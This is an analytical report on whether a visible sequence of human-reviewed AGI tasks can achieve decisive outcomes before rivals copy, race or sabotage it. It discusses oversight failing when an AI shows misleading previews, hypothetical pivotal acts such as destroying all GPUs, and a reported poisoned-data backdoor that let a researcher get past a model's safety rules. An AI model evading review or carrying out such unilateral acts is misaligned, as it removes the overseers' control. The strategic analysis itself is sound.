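# How rivals can respond to a long, visible sequence of bounded AI tasks

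## Bounded tasks, human review and what counts as decisive

Task-based AGI is a proposed way of using artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can, without giving it a goal to pursue by itself. People assign it one limited job at a time and check the result before deciding on the next. A big project becomes a sequence of jobs, such as a design, then a model, then a test, then a factory. The sequence takes months or years, and outsiders can see a good part of it. They have time to copy the project, race it, attack it or prepare for it, so it is an open question whether the project can still settle what its owner set out to settle. This report calls the owner, which may be a company, a state or a coalition, the leader. A rival is any actor with both the means and a reason to respond.

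Most of the vocabulary comes from two writers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs into types in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed a version of one of these types on Arbital, an encyclopaedia-like website about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend).

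### Orders, questions and review

In Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky defines a task-directed AGI as one that follows a series of orders from people, each small enough to complete with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls such a system a "genie". According to *Superintelligence 15*, a set of reading-group notes on his chapter, a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, whereas a "sovereign" acts in the world on its own, possibly for very long-range ends.

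Arbital's stock example of an order is to paint all cars pink. The system works out which outcomes would fulfil the order and drafts a plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects. The user then questions the system until satisfied that the plan is acceptable. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* treats getting all of this to work as a single large research problem. The user can still intervene once the job is under way. The requirements in Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* include an abort button that stops both the AI and anything it has set going, such as half-built nanomachines. The AI must also ask before developing any new technology or taking over any new resources that the job needs. When the job ends, people examine the result before they order anything else. This examination is the review, and the thing examined, which may be a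 design, a tool, a model, a test or a factory, is an intermediate result.

Making a job bounded takes more than a deadline. The illustration in Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* is the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and ends up with a flooded workshop. Suppose the broomstick runs a program that scores an outcome 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m. and 0 if it is not, and that picks whichever course of action has the highest expected score. The target is small, nearby and soon over. But the program never assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the cauldron being full, since a camera might be faulty or a memory corrupt. One more bucket always nudges the probability up. Writing $U$ for the score and $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3$ for more and more laborious courses of action, the program faces an endless series in which more work is always slightly better:

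$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_2] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_3] < \dots$$

The fix is to have the broomstick accept any course of action with an expected score of at least 0.95, carry it out, and stop. This rule still allows it to flood the workshop on the way to 0.95, or to do any amount of damage after 1 p.m., so the designers also need separate limits on effort and side effects. They need to bound every process inside the system too, because a routine that improves memory efficiency as far as possible would make the system's work open-ended again.

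Yudkowsky thinks that an AI of this kind might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can stop and ask about an order if it notices that the order is ambiguous. Its job has an end, and it needs only enough power to do that job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. People have to explain only the one job to it, such as curing cancer without killing the patients, while a sovereign would need an adequate description of everything humans value. Even so, according to Arbital, the improvement may only be from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

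This approach also has drawbacks. Whoever gives the orders holds great power, and the temptation to misuse it lasts as long as the system runs, whereas a sovereign's makers face that temptation mainly while they are building it. A stop order helps only if the system still takes orders. Review can also fail. *Superintelligence 15* describes an AI that misunderstands its users' values and so cannot tell which detail of a complicated future to show them. Its preview looks fine, but the outcome is a catastrophe. According to the same notes, human oversight may also be too slow for supervised AIs to compete with unsupervised ones, a concern to which Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave very different weight.

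### Decisive outcomes, leads and pivotal acts

An outcome is decisive if the matter ends up settled the way the leader wanted, whatever rivals do from the moment they learn of the plan. This is a demanding test, and many plans look decisive only because people tested them against just one response, in which rivals carry on as though nothing had happened.

A lead alone falls well short of being decisive. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but the Soviet test of 1949 ended its monopoly. A one-year lead is decisive only if something the leader does in that year lasts after rivals catch up.

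Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is broader than a decisive outcome. He defines it, as quoted in *counter considerations on ai arms races*, as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". One actor holds this position over all the others, but might never use it. A decisive outcome concerns only one matter. For example, a country could make its water supply permanently impossible to hack without dominating anyone. Advocates of racing tend to use milder terms. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote of "robust military superiority", which could fall far short of Bostrom's standard because the inferior side may still have options.

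EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* makes two points that also apply on a smaller scale. First, whether an advantage is decisive depends on the period, since a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Second, domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant actor may have to be safe from future attacks as well as existing ones. For example, a shield that stops every missile now in service is not decisive if the next generation of missiles gets through.

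A pivotal act commonly means a single large action meant to end the period in which AI could destroy humanity. Arbital's *Pivotal act* formally defines it more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Yudkowsky deliberately guards the term against looser use, because people who work on a smaller problem are tempted to argue that it is "relevant" to the large one through a long chain of maybes. He illustrates the distinction with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal, and the dealing stops at the first ace. A card that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and neither is a card that slows the dealing by 1%. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers,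 are not pivotal either.

A decisive outcome need not be pivotal, since a state could end a military stand-off for good while companies everywhere went on building dangerous AI. A pivotal act also doesn't have to settle everything. One of Arbital's candidate pivotal acts is to have an AI copy fifty human researchers into software and run them at ten thousand times normal speed, giving them ample time to work on alignment. They might still fail, but the odds would be quite different.

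### Why there may be no weak pivotal act

The main obstacle for anyone who hopes to use only modest, controllable AI is an argument by Yudkowsky, which *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes and accepts. The argument depends on the idea of a passively safe AI, meaning one too weak to do serious harm even if its goals are wrong.

Suppose a careful developer builds only passively safe systems. Those systems hurt nobody, but within months or a few years others can build dangerous ones, and eventually one of them does. So the careful developer has to use AI to prevent this. Yudkowsky's example is destroying all GPUs, the processors used to train AI, which he offers as a rough gauge of how much power the job takes and not as a recommendation. People can't do anything of the kind with the means they already have, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as strong.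 Overcoming their resistance takes a system that can work out what its operators could not. A system that capable is no longer harmless through weakness, so its safety depends on its designers having got the design right. A passively safe system is therefore too weak to perform a pivotal act, meaning one that stops others from building dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to human checking. He argued that if people can foresee everything an AI's plan will lead to, the plan does not go much beyond their own abilities, and that they cannot check a plan that does. This seems to me too strong as a general rule.

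A mathematical proof can take years to find and minutes to verify, and an engineer can test an interceptor without being able to design one. But a narrower worry about human review remains, because flight tests show that the interceptor hits its target but don't reveal what else is in the design.

The main argument is also a negative claim about every act anyone might think of, so listing acts that fail can't establish it. Arbital leaves the matter partly open, since its central question about limited AI is which pivotal act would make an AI that does that act, and not some other things, much safer to build.

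### Splitting the act into tasks

Yudkowsky's argument concerns one act by one system, and a sequence of bounded tasks seems to answer it. If the act is divided into smaller tasks, no single task has to be pivotal. Each can be limited enough for people to check, while the power comes from all of them together. Two hypothetical plans illustrate this.

In the missile-defence plan, a state that lives under the threat of its rivals' nuclear missiles orders five tasks:

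1. *Interceptor design*: drawings and simulations of a cheap missile that can hit a warhead in flight.
2. *Tracking model*: software that tells warheads from decoys, which reviewers check against radar recordings of past tests.
3. *Flight tests*: a few dozen prototypes, fired at dummy warheads.
4. *Factory*: a plant that can turn out thousands of interceptors a year.
5. *Deployment*: interceptors and radars in place across the country and switched on.

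The state wants its rivals to lose the power to threaten it while it keeps the power to threaten them. For that to be decisive, the shield has to hold against everything rivals might try, including more warheads, better decoys, weapons that fly low or arrive by ship, and a strike on the factory before it opens. It also has to remain the only shield. If a rival builds one too, neither side can threaten the other, and the leader has only created a new balance. The plan depends on rivals lacking a shield because of the state's aim, not because of the hardware. A state that only wanted to keep warheads off its own cities would lose nothing if its rival's cities were safe as well.

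In the software-repair plan, a coalition sets out to mend the programs that run the world's hospitals, power grids, banks and telephone networks:

1. *Inventory*: a map of which programs matter and what depends on them.
2. *Flaw finder*: a tool that finds weaknesses an attacker could use.
3. *Repair tool*: a tool that fixes those weaknesses and demonstrates that the program otherwise behaves as before.
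4. *Trial*: repairs to the water utilities of one country, with engineers watching for breakages.
5. *Rollout*: repairs everywhere, with upkeep as the software changes.

Here a decisive outcome means that attackers, with whatever AI they have by then, cannot do large-scale damage through this software, and that this stays true. A rival who copies the repair tool and fixes its own systems brings that outcome closer, so the plan's value mostly does not depend on rivals lacking the result. The exception is the flaw finder, because until the rollout is complete, anyone who steals a copy can use it to find flaws that are still unfixed. Spy agencies that rely on such flaws also have a reason to keep them unfixed.

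Neither plan is a pivotal act as it stands. Fixing software belongs with curing cancer on Arbital's list of acts that aren't pivotal, though it would close one route a hostile AI might use to seize computers. The missile shield could become part of a pivotal act only if its owner used its immunity to make everyone else stop building dangerous AI.

### Why the argument returns

Splitting a project into tasks makes it safer only if the tasks are easier than the whole. The tracking model might need as strong an AI as the entire shield would. In that case, that one task would pose nearly all the danger, and the other four would be ordinary engineering. Yudkowsky wanted a task-based AGI to keep enough power for a pivotal act and to be safe because of its design. He did not assume it would be passively safe.

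Even if a weak system can do every piece and people can check every piece, the premise about resistance still holds: the leader's rivals do not want it to succeed, and they are about as strong. A single act by an overwhelmingly capable AI gets past them because it is over before they can respond. A series of modest steps is weaker and slower. If the leader's reviewers can understand an interceptor design, a rival's engineers probably can too, and they can work on it during every month of review. The leader may order the right tasks and approve each one correctly, yet find at deployment that its rivals have advanced since the design began.

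This is a bigger problem for the missile-defence plan, which needs to prevail over actors who will fight it, so Yudkowsky's premise applies to it in full. The software-repair plan needs to beat attackers, but most of the world's hospitals and banks would welcome the repairs. A plan can also rely on consent instead of strength. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of MIRI's technical governance team, have since proposed halting the development of superintelligence through an international agreement led by the United States and China.

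Without consent, a rival has four responses. It can copy an intermediate result, such as the interceptor design or the flaw finder. It can try to finish the remaining steps before the leader does, perhaps with less review. It can stop the plan through sabotage or an attack on the factory or the computers behind it. Or it can prepare defences, such as better decoys and low-flying missiles, so that the finished result achieves less than the leader expected.

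## How long rivals have to respond and what they can see

All four responses take time, and a rival can't start them until it has some idea of what the leader is doing. The leader's chances therefore depend on how many weeks the plan takes and how early and clearly rivals can see it.

### The price of review in weeks

Suppose a plan has $n$ tasks, and each takes $w$ weeks of work followed by $r$ weeks of review. Nobody orders the next task until the review is over, so the plan takes $n(w + r)$ weeks. A rival attempts the same plan and works equally fast, but reviews each result for only $r'$ weeks. The leader finishes first only if its head start $H$ is longer than the difference:

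$$H > n(w + r) - n(w + r') = n(r - r')$$

If a sequence has five tasks, each with four weeks of work and three weeks of review ($n = 5$, $w = 4$, $r = 3$), the leader needs 35 weeks. A rival that skips review ($r' = 0$) needs 20, so the leader has to start more than 15 weeks earlier to finish first. If the rival spends one week on each review, the leader needs a head start of more than 10 weeks.

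The result does not depend on the working time $w$, even when some tasks take much longer than others. If the factory in the missile-defence plan takes the leader two years to build, it also takes the rival two years, so the leader's handicap is still the total time it spends on extra review. The calculation assumes that the rival starts from nothing and never has to redo a step. A rival that can copy the leader's results needs less time, and one that builds on an unnoticed mistake may need much more.

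Now suppose better AI does the work eight times faster while people review at the same pace as before. Each task takes half a week of work and three weeks of review. The leader's plan shrinks only by half, from 35 weeks to 17.5, while the rival's shrinks from 20 weeks to 2.5. The leader still needs a head start of 15 weeks, but the rival could now carry out the plan six times in that period.

The change is easier to see if the lead is a number of finished tasks. Suppose the leader has finished and reviewed $k$ tasks when the rival begins its first. The leader has $(n - k)(w + r)$ weeks to go and a rival that skips review has $nw$, so the leader finishes first if

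$$k > \frac{nr}{w + r}$$

| Weeks of work per task | Leader's plan | Rival's plan without review | Head start needed | Finished tasks needed when the rival starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 weeks | 20 weeks | over 15 weeks | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 20 weeks | 5 weeks | over 15 weeks | 4 of 5 |
| ½ | 17.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | over 15 weeks | all 5 |

In the bottom row, the leader has finished four of its five tasks but still loses, because its last task takes three and a half weeks and the rival does all five in two and a half.

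### Christiano's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano raised the same handicap in a discussion with Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital's page about task-directed AGI. He argued that an AI that needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision is at a great disadvantage, because this involvement "will rapidly become impractical". He expected the burden to compound, since people making hard decisions would need help from other AI systems, which would in turn need people to make decisions for them. For instance, if each review raises ten questions for other AIs, and each answer needs the same kind of review, there are a thousand reviews three levels down. The review time $r$ would then grow as the tasks got harder.

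Christiano's alternative was an AI that predicts what people would tell it. To keep the comparison fair, he imagined taking an AI that works safely with human involvement and changing only what it does when it would consult a person. The new version consults the person with a small probability, and otherwise predicts the answer and continues as though it had received it.

Yudkowsky didn't dispute the delay but replied on safety grounds. He thought it much easier to build an AI that asks a person than one that can reliably predict the person's answer where it matters most. In his example, a person can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The person would have seen the mistake at once, but nothing in the AI's data indicated it. He also worried that small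 omissions would add up. If a person would make some vital remark about once in a hundred rounds, the best prediction for any single round is that they won't make it, so an AI that always follows the best prediction will always miss the remark.

Christiano thought most such errors would be harmless. He argued that an AI predicting his instructions would be unlikely to predict an order that led to his death, and that it wouldn't need a subtle grasp of human values to avoid that mistake. By the end, the two mostly agreed that the modified AI would be about as safe as the original if its predictions were accurate enough. They still disagreed about whether any AI that people ought to build could predict that well.

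Christiano's method would cut the leader's expected review time for the five-task plan from 15 weeks to 3 if people check each result with a probability of one in five. But there is then about a one-in-three chance ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$) that nobody checks any of the five. Occasional checks work much better for an AI that makes thousands of similar small decisions, where a recurring fault will show up sooner or later, than for a plan with five large and very different steps.

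### How much work still waits for people

Software companies are already running into a version of Christiano's problem. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that human developers then review it. AI agents and developers together finished one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. But Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, wrote in April that the bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, describes a study in which code written rose by 741%, changes submitted for review by 65%, and software releases by only 20%. The study suggests that people's capacity for review had stayed much the same. Releases would also rise that little if writing code had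 originally been only about a fifth of the job.

AI research at Google DeepMind still involves people. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), some parts of the research were becoming automated by October, but the research as a whole had not sped up significantly.

A careless rival can drop review, but it can't cut its 20 weeks to two and a half as long as the work itself needs people to guide the AI through each task.

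That may not be true for long. In late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't flatly contradict the October finding, since AI can contribute a great deal to progress before the overall pace visibly changes. Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day of work by its human researchers.

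People do the largest share of the work where someone has to choose or judge. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy. Even on short tasks, the agents' results were uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running trained models.

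Agents do much worse when they have to come up with the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers had just published, which the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

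Bounded tasks are the kind of well-defined job that agents are getting good at, so the time spent doing them should shrink early, while judging the results stays slow. That moves the leader down the table, towards the row where even finishing four out of five tasks is not enough.

### What leaks at each stage

A head start in weeks counts only while rivals do nothing, and they may do nothing because they don't know about the leader's progress. The detection lag is the time between when the leader completes a step and when a rival learns of it. In the original example, the leader finishes work on its first task in week 4. A rival that learns of this $d$ weeks later and starts from nothing, without review, finishes in week $24 + d$. The leader finishes in week 35, so it needs a detection lag of more than 11 weeks to finish first. If the work goes eight times faster, the leader needs a lag of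 more than 14.5 weeks, which is most of a plan that now lasts only 17.5 weeks.

Whether the leader can stay unnoticed for that long depends on the kind of step. Large purchases can give a plan away before any task is finished. Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) lists chips, computing power and data centres as the things states can most readily watch. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps adds patterns of energy use. But a new data centre reveals how much computing its owner can do and very little about what the computing is for. A leader that already owns enough computers might design its interceptor without buying anything a rival would notice.

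Rivals can also get clues from staff. A state planning a missile shield needs radar and rocket engineers, and other people in a small profession notice when colleagues change jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Published results and released products are much more informative, but developers choose when to release them. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. Arnold also points out that Chinese companies increasingly publish their models openly, which makes them easier to follow than you might expect given their closed laboratories.

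Tests and deployment are hard to conceal. Radars and satellites can detect an interceptor's flight, and test ranges normally warn ships and aircraft to keep away. In the software-repair plan, the trial involves engineers at every water utility in a country, and the rollout puts the repairs on computers that the coalition's rivals own or can buy. Attackers who hear of the trial when it starts in week 21 have 14 weeks to use the flaws they know about before the repairs reach everyone.

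Suppose that the design and tracking model for the missile-defence plan stay secret, and that rivals first learn of the plan after 14 weeks, when flight tests begin at the start of the third task. The leader then needs another 21 weeks, but a rival that starts from nothing and skips review needs only 20, so it would finish a week earlier despite the leader's secrecy.

More realistic durations don't rescue it. Call the working times of the five tasks $w_1$ to $w_5$ and the review times $r_1$ to $r_5$. When the tests begin, both sides have the tests, the factory and the deployment ahead of them. The rival also has to do the design and the tracking model, and the leader also has to do its last three reviews. So the rival finishes first if

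$$w_1 + w_2 < r_3 + r_4 + r_5$$

Only the time spent on the design and the software matters, and AI speeds those up most. The time it takes to build the factory makes no difference.

### The gap between internal and public models

A rival that judges the leader by the AI it sells may greatly underestimate it, since developers have their models before customers do. Testing accounts for some of this gap. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in the same collection as Kreps that companies typically reported a few days to a few weeks of external testing in 2025. Two years earlier, they had sometimes held finished models back for many months. He attributed the change partly to more mature safety processes and partly to competition.

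Rivals may also learn that a model exists before they can use it. On 30 September 2026, Google described its model Gemini 4 Argon as "rolling out soon" in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The model can find and repair security flaws, much like the tools in the software-repair plan. Google first limited it to security experts and chosen partners, as Ginzburg reported for the Israeli news site ynet in *Google reveals a new AI model but is in no hurry to release it* (2026). Rivals therefore learned of the model at once, though most of them couldn't try it. They can't learn of a model this way if its developer never announces it, and a state with a missile-tracking model would have no reason to announce it.

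METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the fullest outside assessment of how much a company's internal AI is helping it, using extensive access that Anthropic provided. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could speed up other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what it showed overall. A foreign intelligence service with a few stolen documents is unlikely to judge more accurately how much AI is helping a company.

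A gap of three months, or 13 weeks, would cover the 11-week detection lag that the leader needs in the original example, but not the 14.5 weeks needed once AI has sped up the work. The leader can't see its rivals' internal models either, or find out how carefully they review, so it has to guess both $w$ and $r'$ for them. If it thinks it has a 15-week head start, it may be comparing itself with models that its rivals stopped using months ago.

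### Seeing a step without knowing its purpose

Even a rival that detects a step immediately may not know what it is for. Suppose a rival's radars pick up an interceptor test. The state might want interceptors to protect a few military bases, which the rival would regard as harmless, or it might be building a shield over the whole country. Before the test, the rival thinks there is a 10% chance of the shield. It would expect to see a test like this with a probability of 90% if the state were building a shield and 60% if it were only protecting bases. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a shield is now

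$$P(\text{shield} \mid \text{test}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.09}{0.63} \approx 14\%$$

The rival could not miss the test but learned very little from it, because both plans need it. Then the state starts work on a factory that can make thousands of interceptors a year. If the rival sees an 80% chance of this under the shield plan and a 5% chance under the other, its estimate that the state is following the shield plan rises from 14% to 73%.

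In the 35-week plan, the factory starts in week 21, when 14 weeks remain. A rival needs 20 weeks to build its own shield, so it won't have enough time if it waits until the factory starts, when it can be reasonably sure. If it starts building when it sees the test, it has enough time but is acting on a 14% suspicion.

A rival can rationally respond to a 14% chance of a shield. Suppose a response would fully prevent the harm that the shield would do to the rival, but would itself do the rival an eighth as much harm. The response is worthwhile whenever the chance of a shield is above 12.5%. The rival would not have responded at 10%, but it does once the test raises its estimate to 14%, even though it still believes the plan is probably harmless. A leader whose plan is harmless should therefore expect some rivals to respond anyway.

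AI tools can be even more ambiguous than interceptors. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Kreps and Brundage, argue that military and civilian uses of AI are closely intertwined and often functionally identical. For example, anyone who wants to repair or attack the world's software needs a flaw finder, so learning that a coalition has built one should barely change a rival's view of its intentions. Repairs that reach water utilities are much better evidence, but the coalition doesn't get to those until its fourth task.

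### Arnold's case against relying on observation

Arnold's essay criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Such a threat works only if states can tell when a rival is getting close. Arnold thinks they will often misjudge this in one direction or the other. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a push towards superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model architecture and find out too late to do anything.

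He gives several reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress that comes from better algorithms or more efficient use of data, as DeepSeek's R1 showed. Progress may come in bursts that end before an intelligence service understands them. Frontier development is also spread across at least a dozen American laboratories and more in allied countries. Intelligence-gathering also creates dangers, since a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the result too, and states have strong reasons to release false information about how advanced they are.

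Rivals are also more likely to act hastily if they fear missing something. If each side believes that looking close to success will provoke the other to attack, each has a reason to attack first.

A sequence of reviewed tasks avoids some of these problems. Arnold's worry about bursts of progress is strongest for a system that improves itself in days, whereas a leader that stops for three weeks after every task gives observers time to catch up. A factory or a field of radars is also easier to find than an algorithm. But his point about algorithms applies fully to the design and the tracking model, which might leave no physical trace. His point about spying is a bigger problem for the leader than for MAIM. The leader might welcome a rival looking closely enough to see that the software-repair plan is harmless, but a rival with that access can also steal the flaw finder.

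### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Kreps argues that if uncertainty is so dangerous, it might be better to get through the uncertain period quickly. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, but its neighbours can't tell whether the weapons are defensive, so they assume the worst and arm as well. She claims that uncertainty about what rivals can do and what they intend leads to more miscalculation than capability itself. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The most dangerous time would then be the uncertain period before AGI arrives, and a fast, fairly open race would shorten it. She also hopes that AGI would help governments foresee how others will react to their moves.

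Kreps's argument depends on moderate openness, in which governments and competing companies can follow test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, even if designs stay secret. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that opens up while its rival stays closed may lose out. She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. OpenAI now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the murky period may be short even if nobody tries to shorten it.

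Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. He expects companies and states in a close race to cut corners on safety and security, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. In the calculation above, competition pushes the leader's $r$ down towards its rival's $r'$. The collection's editors set his paper beside Kreps's and left the question open, though he did not write it as a reply to hers.

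Whether they conflict depends on where the speed comes from. In the 35-week plan, the rival has seven weeks between the first interceptor test and the start of the factory to wonder what the test was for. When AI makes the work eight times faster, this gap shrinks to three and a half weeks, and Brundage has little reason to object because the reviews take as long as before. But three of those weeks are now review, so any large further gain has to come from shortening the reviews, and the leader can't follow Kreps that far without doing what Brundage warns against.

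Kreps's argument also works better for some plans than for others. The Cuban crisis, one of her own examples, began when American spy planes photographed the missile sites and Washington was alarmed by what it saw. The missile-defence plan has the same problem, because a rival that fully understands it knows it is about to lose its deterrent and has a strong reason to act. In the software-repair plan, most of the suspicion comes from not knowing what the flaw finder is for, so a clearer view would calm nearly everyone except the attackers and spy agencies that depend on unrepaired flaws.

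## Copying intermediate results

The rivals in the calculations so far started from nothing. A real rival can save work by using what the leader has already finished. The copying ratio $c$ is the time a rival needs to reproduce a result, divided by the time the leader needed to create it. If the leader spends four weeks on its tracking model and a rival reproduces it in two, $c$ is ½. The ratio can be above 1, for example if the rival is short of engineers.

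### What a finished step gives away

A rival may learn only that a step is possible. For example, if its radars detect an interceptor hitting a dummy warhead, it knows that a cheap missile can do this, but not how. Suppose there are three plausible ways to guide the missile, only one works, and each takes two weeks to try. The leader tries them in random order, which takes two attempts, or four weeks, on average. A rival that knows only that one of them works faces the same search, so $c$ is still 1. But the rival is now more willing to begin the search, which it may have refused to fund before the test because it thought all three ways would probably fail.

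A rival that learns which kind of guidance works can skip the search and needs only one two-week attempt, so $c$ falls to ½. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing knowledge of this sort, in more than two thousand pages of trade secrets, some of them on how Google runs its AI data centres. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, quotes Ding telling a chat group that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

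A working tool lowers the ratio most, because software costs almost nothing to duplicate. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a thief with enough computers can run it immediately, so $c$ is close to 0 for stolen weights. Mahmood contrasts stolen weights with trade secrets, which often take a lot of further work to apply.

Outsiders can't always tell whether a rival had access to a tool or only knew that it could be built. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but hid most of its reasoning and didn't publish the training method. DeepSeek released its comparable R1 four months later. If DeepSeek knew only that such a model was possible, the short gap suggests that this knowledge helps rivals a lot. But the House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models,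 which would have given it something much closer to the tool itself.

### How far behind a copier finishes

Consider a rival that can reproduce steps but can't originate any. The leader has $n$ tasks, each with $w$ weeks of work and $r$ weeks of review, as before. The rival learns of each result $d$ weeks after the work is done, reproduces it in $cw$ weeks, and reviews its copy for $r'$ weeks. A new result appears every $w + r$ weeks, so the rival keeps pace if it finishes each copy within that time:

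$$cw + r' \le w + r$$

If it does, no backlog builds up, and it can start on the last result as soon as it sees it. The leader finishes the work on that result in week $n(w + r) - r$ and the review in week $n(w + r)$. Its final margin over the rival is therefore

$$M = \big[n(w + r) - r + d + cw + r'\big] - n(w + r) = d + cw + r' - r$$

The leader's margin does not depend on the number of tasks. A plan with fifty steps gives the leader no larger a margin than a plan with five, because the rival stays the same distance behind throughout.

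In the 35-week plan, $w = 4$ and $r = 3$. Suppose the rival sees each result after one week, copies it in half the time the leader took, and skips review ($d = 1$, $c = ½$, $r' = 0$). The leader finishes work on the last task in week 32. The rival sees the result in week 33 and finishes its copy in week 35, when the leader's last review ends, so the margin is zero.

If results become visible only after review, the rival sees the last result in week 36 and copies it by week 38, so the leader has a margin of three weeks. The leader's review no longer reduces its margin, and $M$ becomes $d + cw + r'$, which can't be negative.

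| What the rival gets | Copying ratio | Margin if results are visible before review | Margin if visible only after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | 1 | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| The method | ½ | 0 weeks | 3 weeks |
| The working tool | 0 | −2 weeks | 1 week |

The ratios for proof and method come from the guidance example, and real ratios will vary a lot from step to step. A negative margin means the rival is using its copy while the leader is still checking the original.

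A slow copier can still keep up with the leader. If it skips review, it has seven weeks for each copy, so it keeps pace as long as $c$ is at most 1.75. Above that, it falls further behind with every task. At $c = 2$, it loses a week per task and finishes ten weeks after the leader.

Faster AI makes the copying ratio less important. If each task takes half a week of work and three weeks of review, and the rival still sees results after a week, the margin is −2 weeks for a rival that steals the tool and −1.5 weeks for one that has to redo everything ($c = 1$). Guarding the method then gains the leader at most half a week. The margin depends mostly on how long the leader's review lasts and how soon the rival sees the result.

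A rival that copies work before the leader has finished reviewing it also copies the mistakes. In the example, the rival finishes copying the interceptor design in week 7, when the leader's reviewers might reject the original. If the rival hears about a rejection, it can copy the corrected design and lose little time, but otherwise it may build the fault into everything that follows. Mahmood describes a similar case with training data, in which one researcher planted manipulated text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek then collected it and used it to train R1. The model ended up with a hidden backdoor that let the researcher get round its safety rules.

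### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A developer can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. It still has to train a model, but it doesn't have to discover how to get good answers. The technique is legitimate in itself, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about companies that use fake accounts to distil a competitor's model against its terms of service.

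In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying outputs from its Claude models in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP. By September Anthropic had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected campaigns. That month, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of the companies' development work, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

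Rivals notice a new product very quickly when anyone can use it online. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

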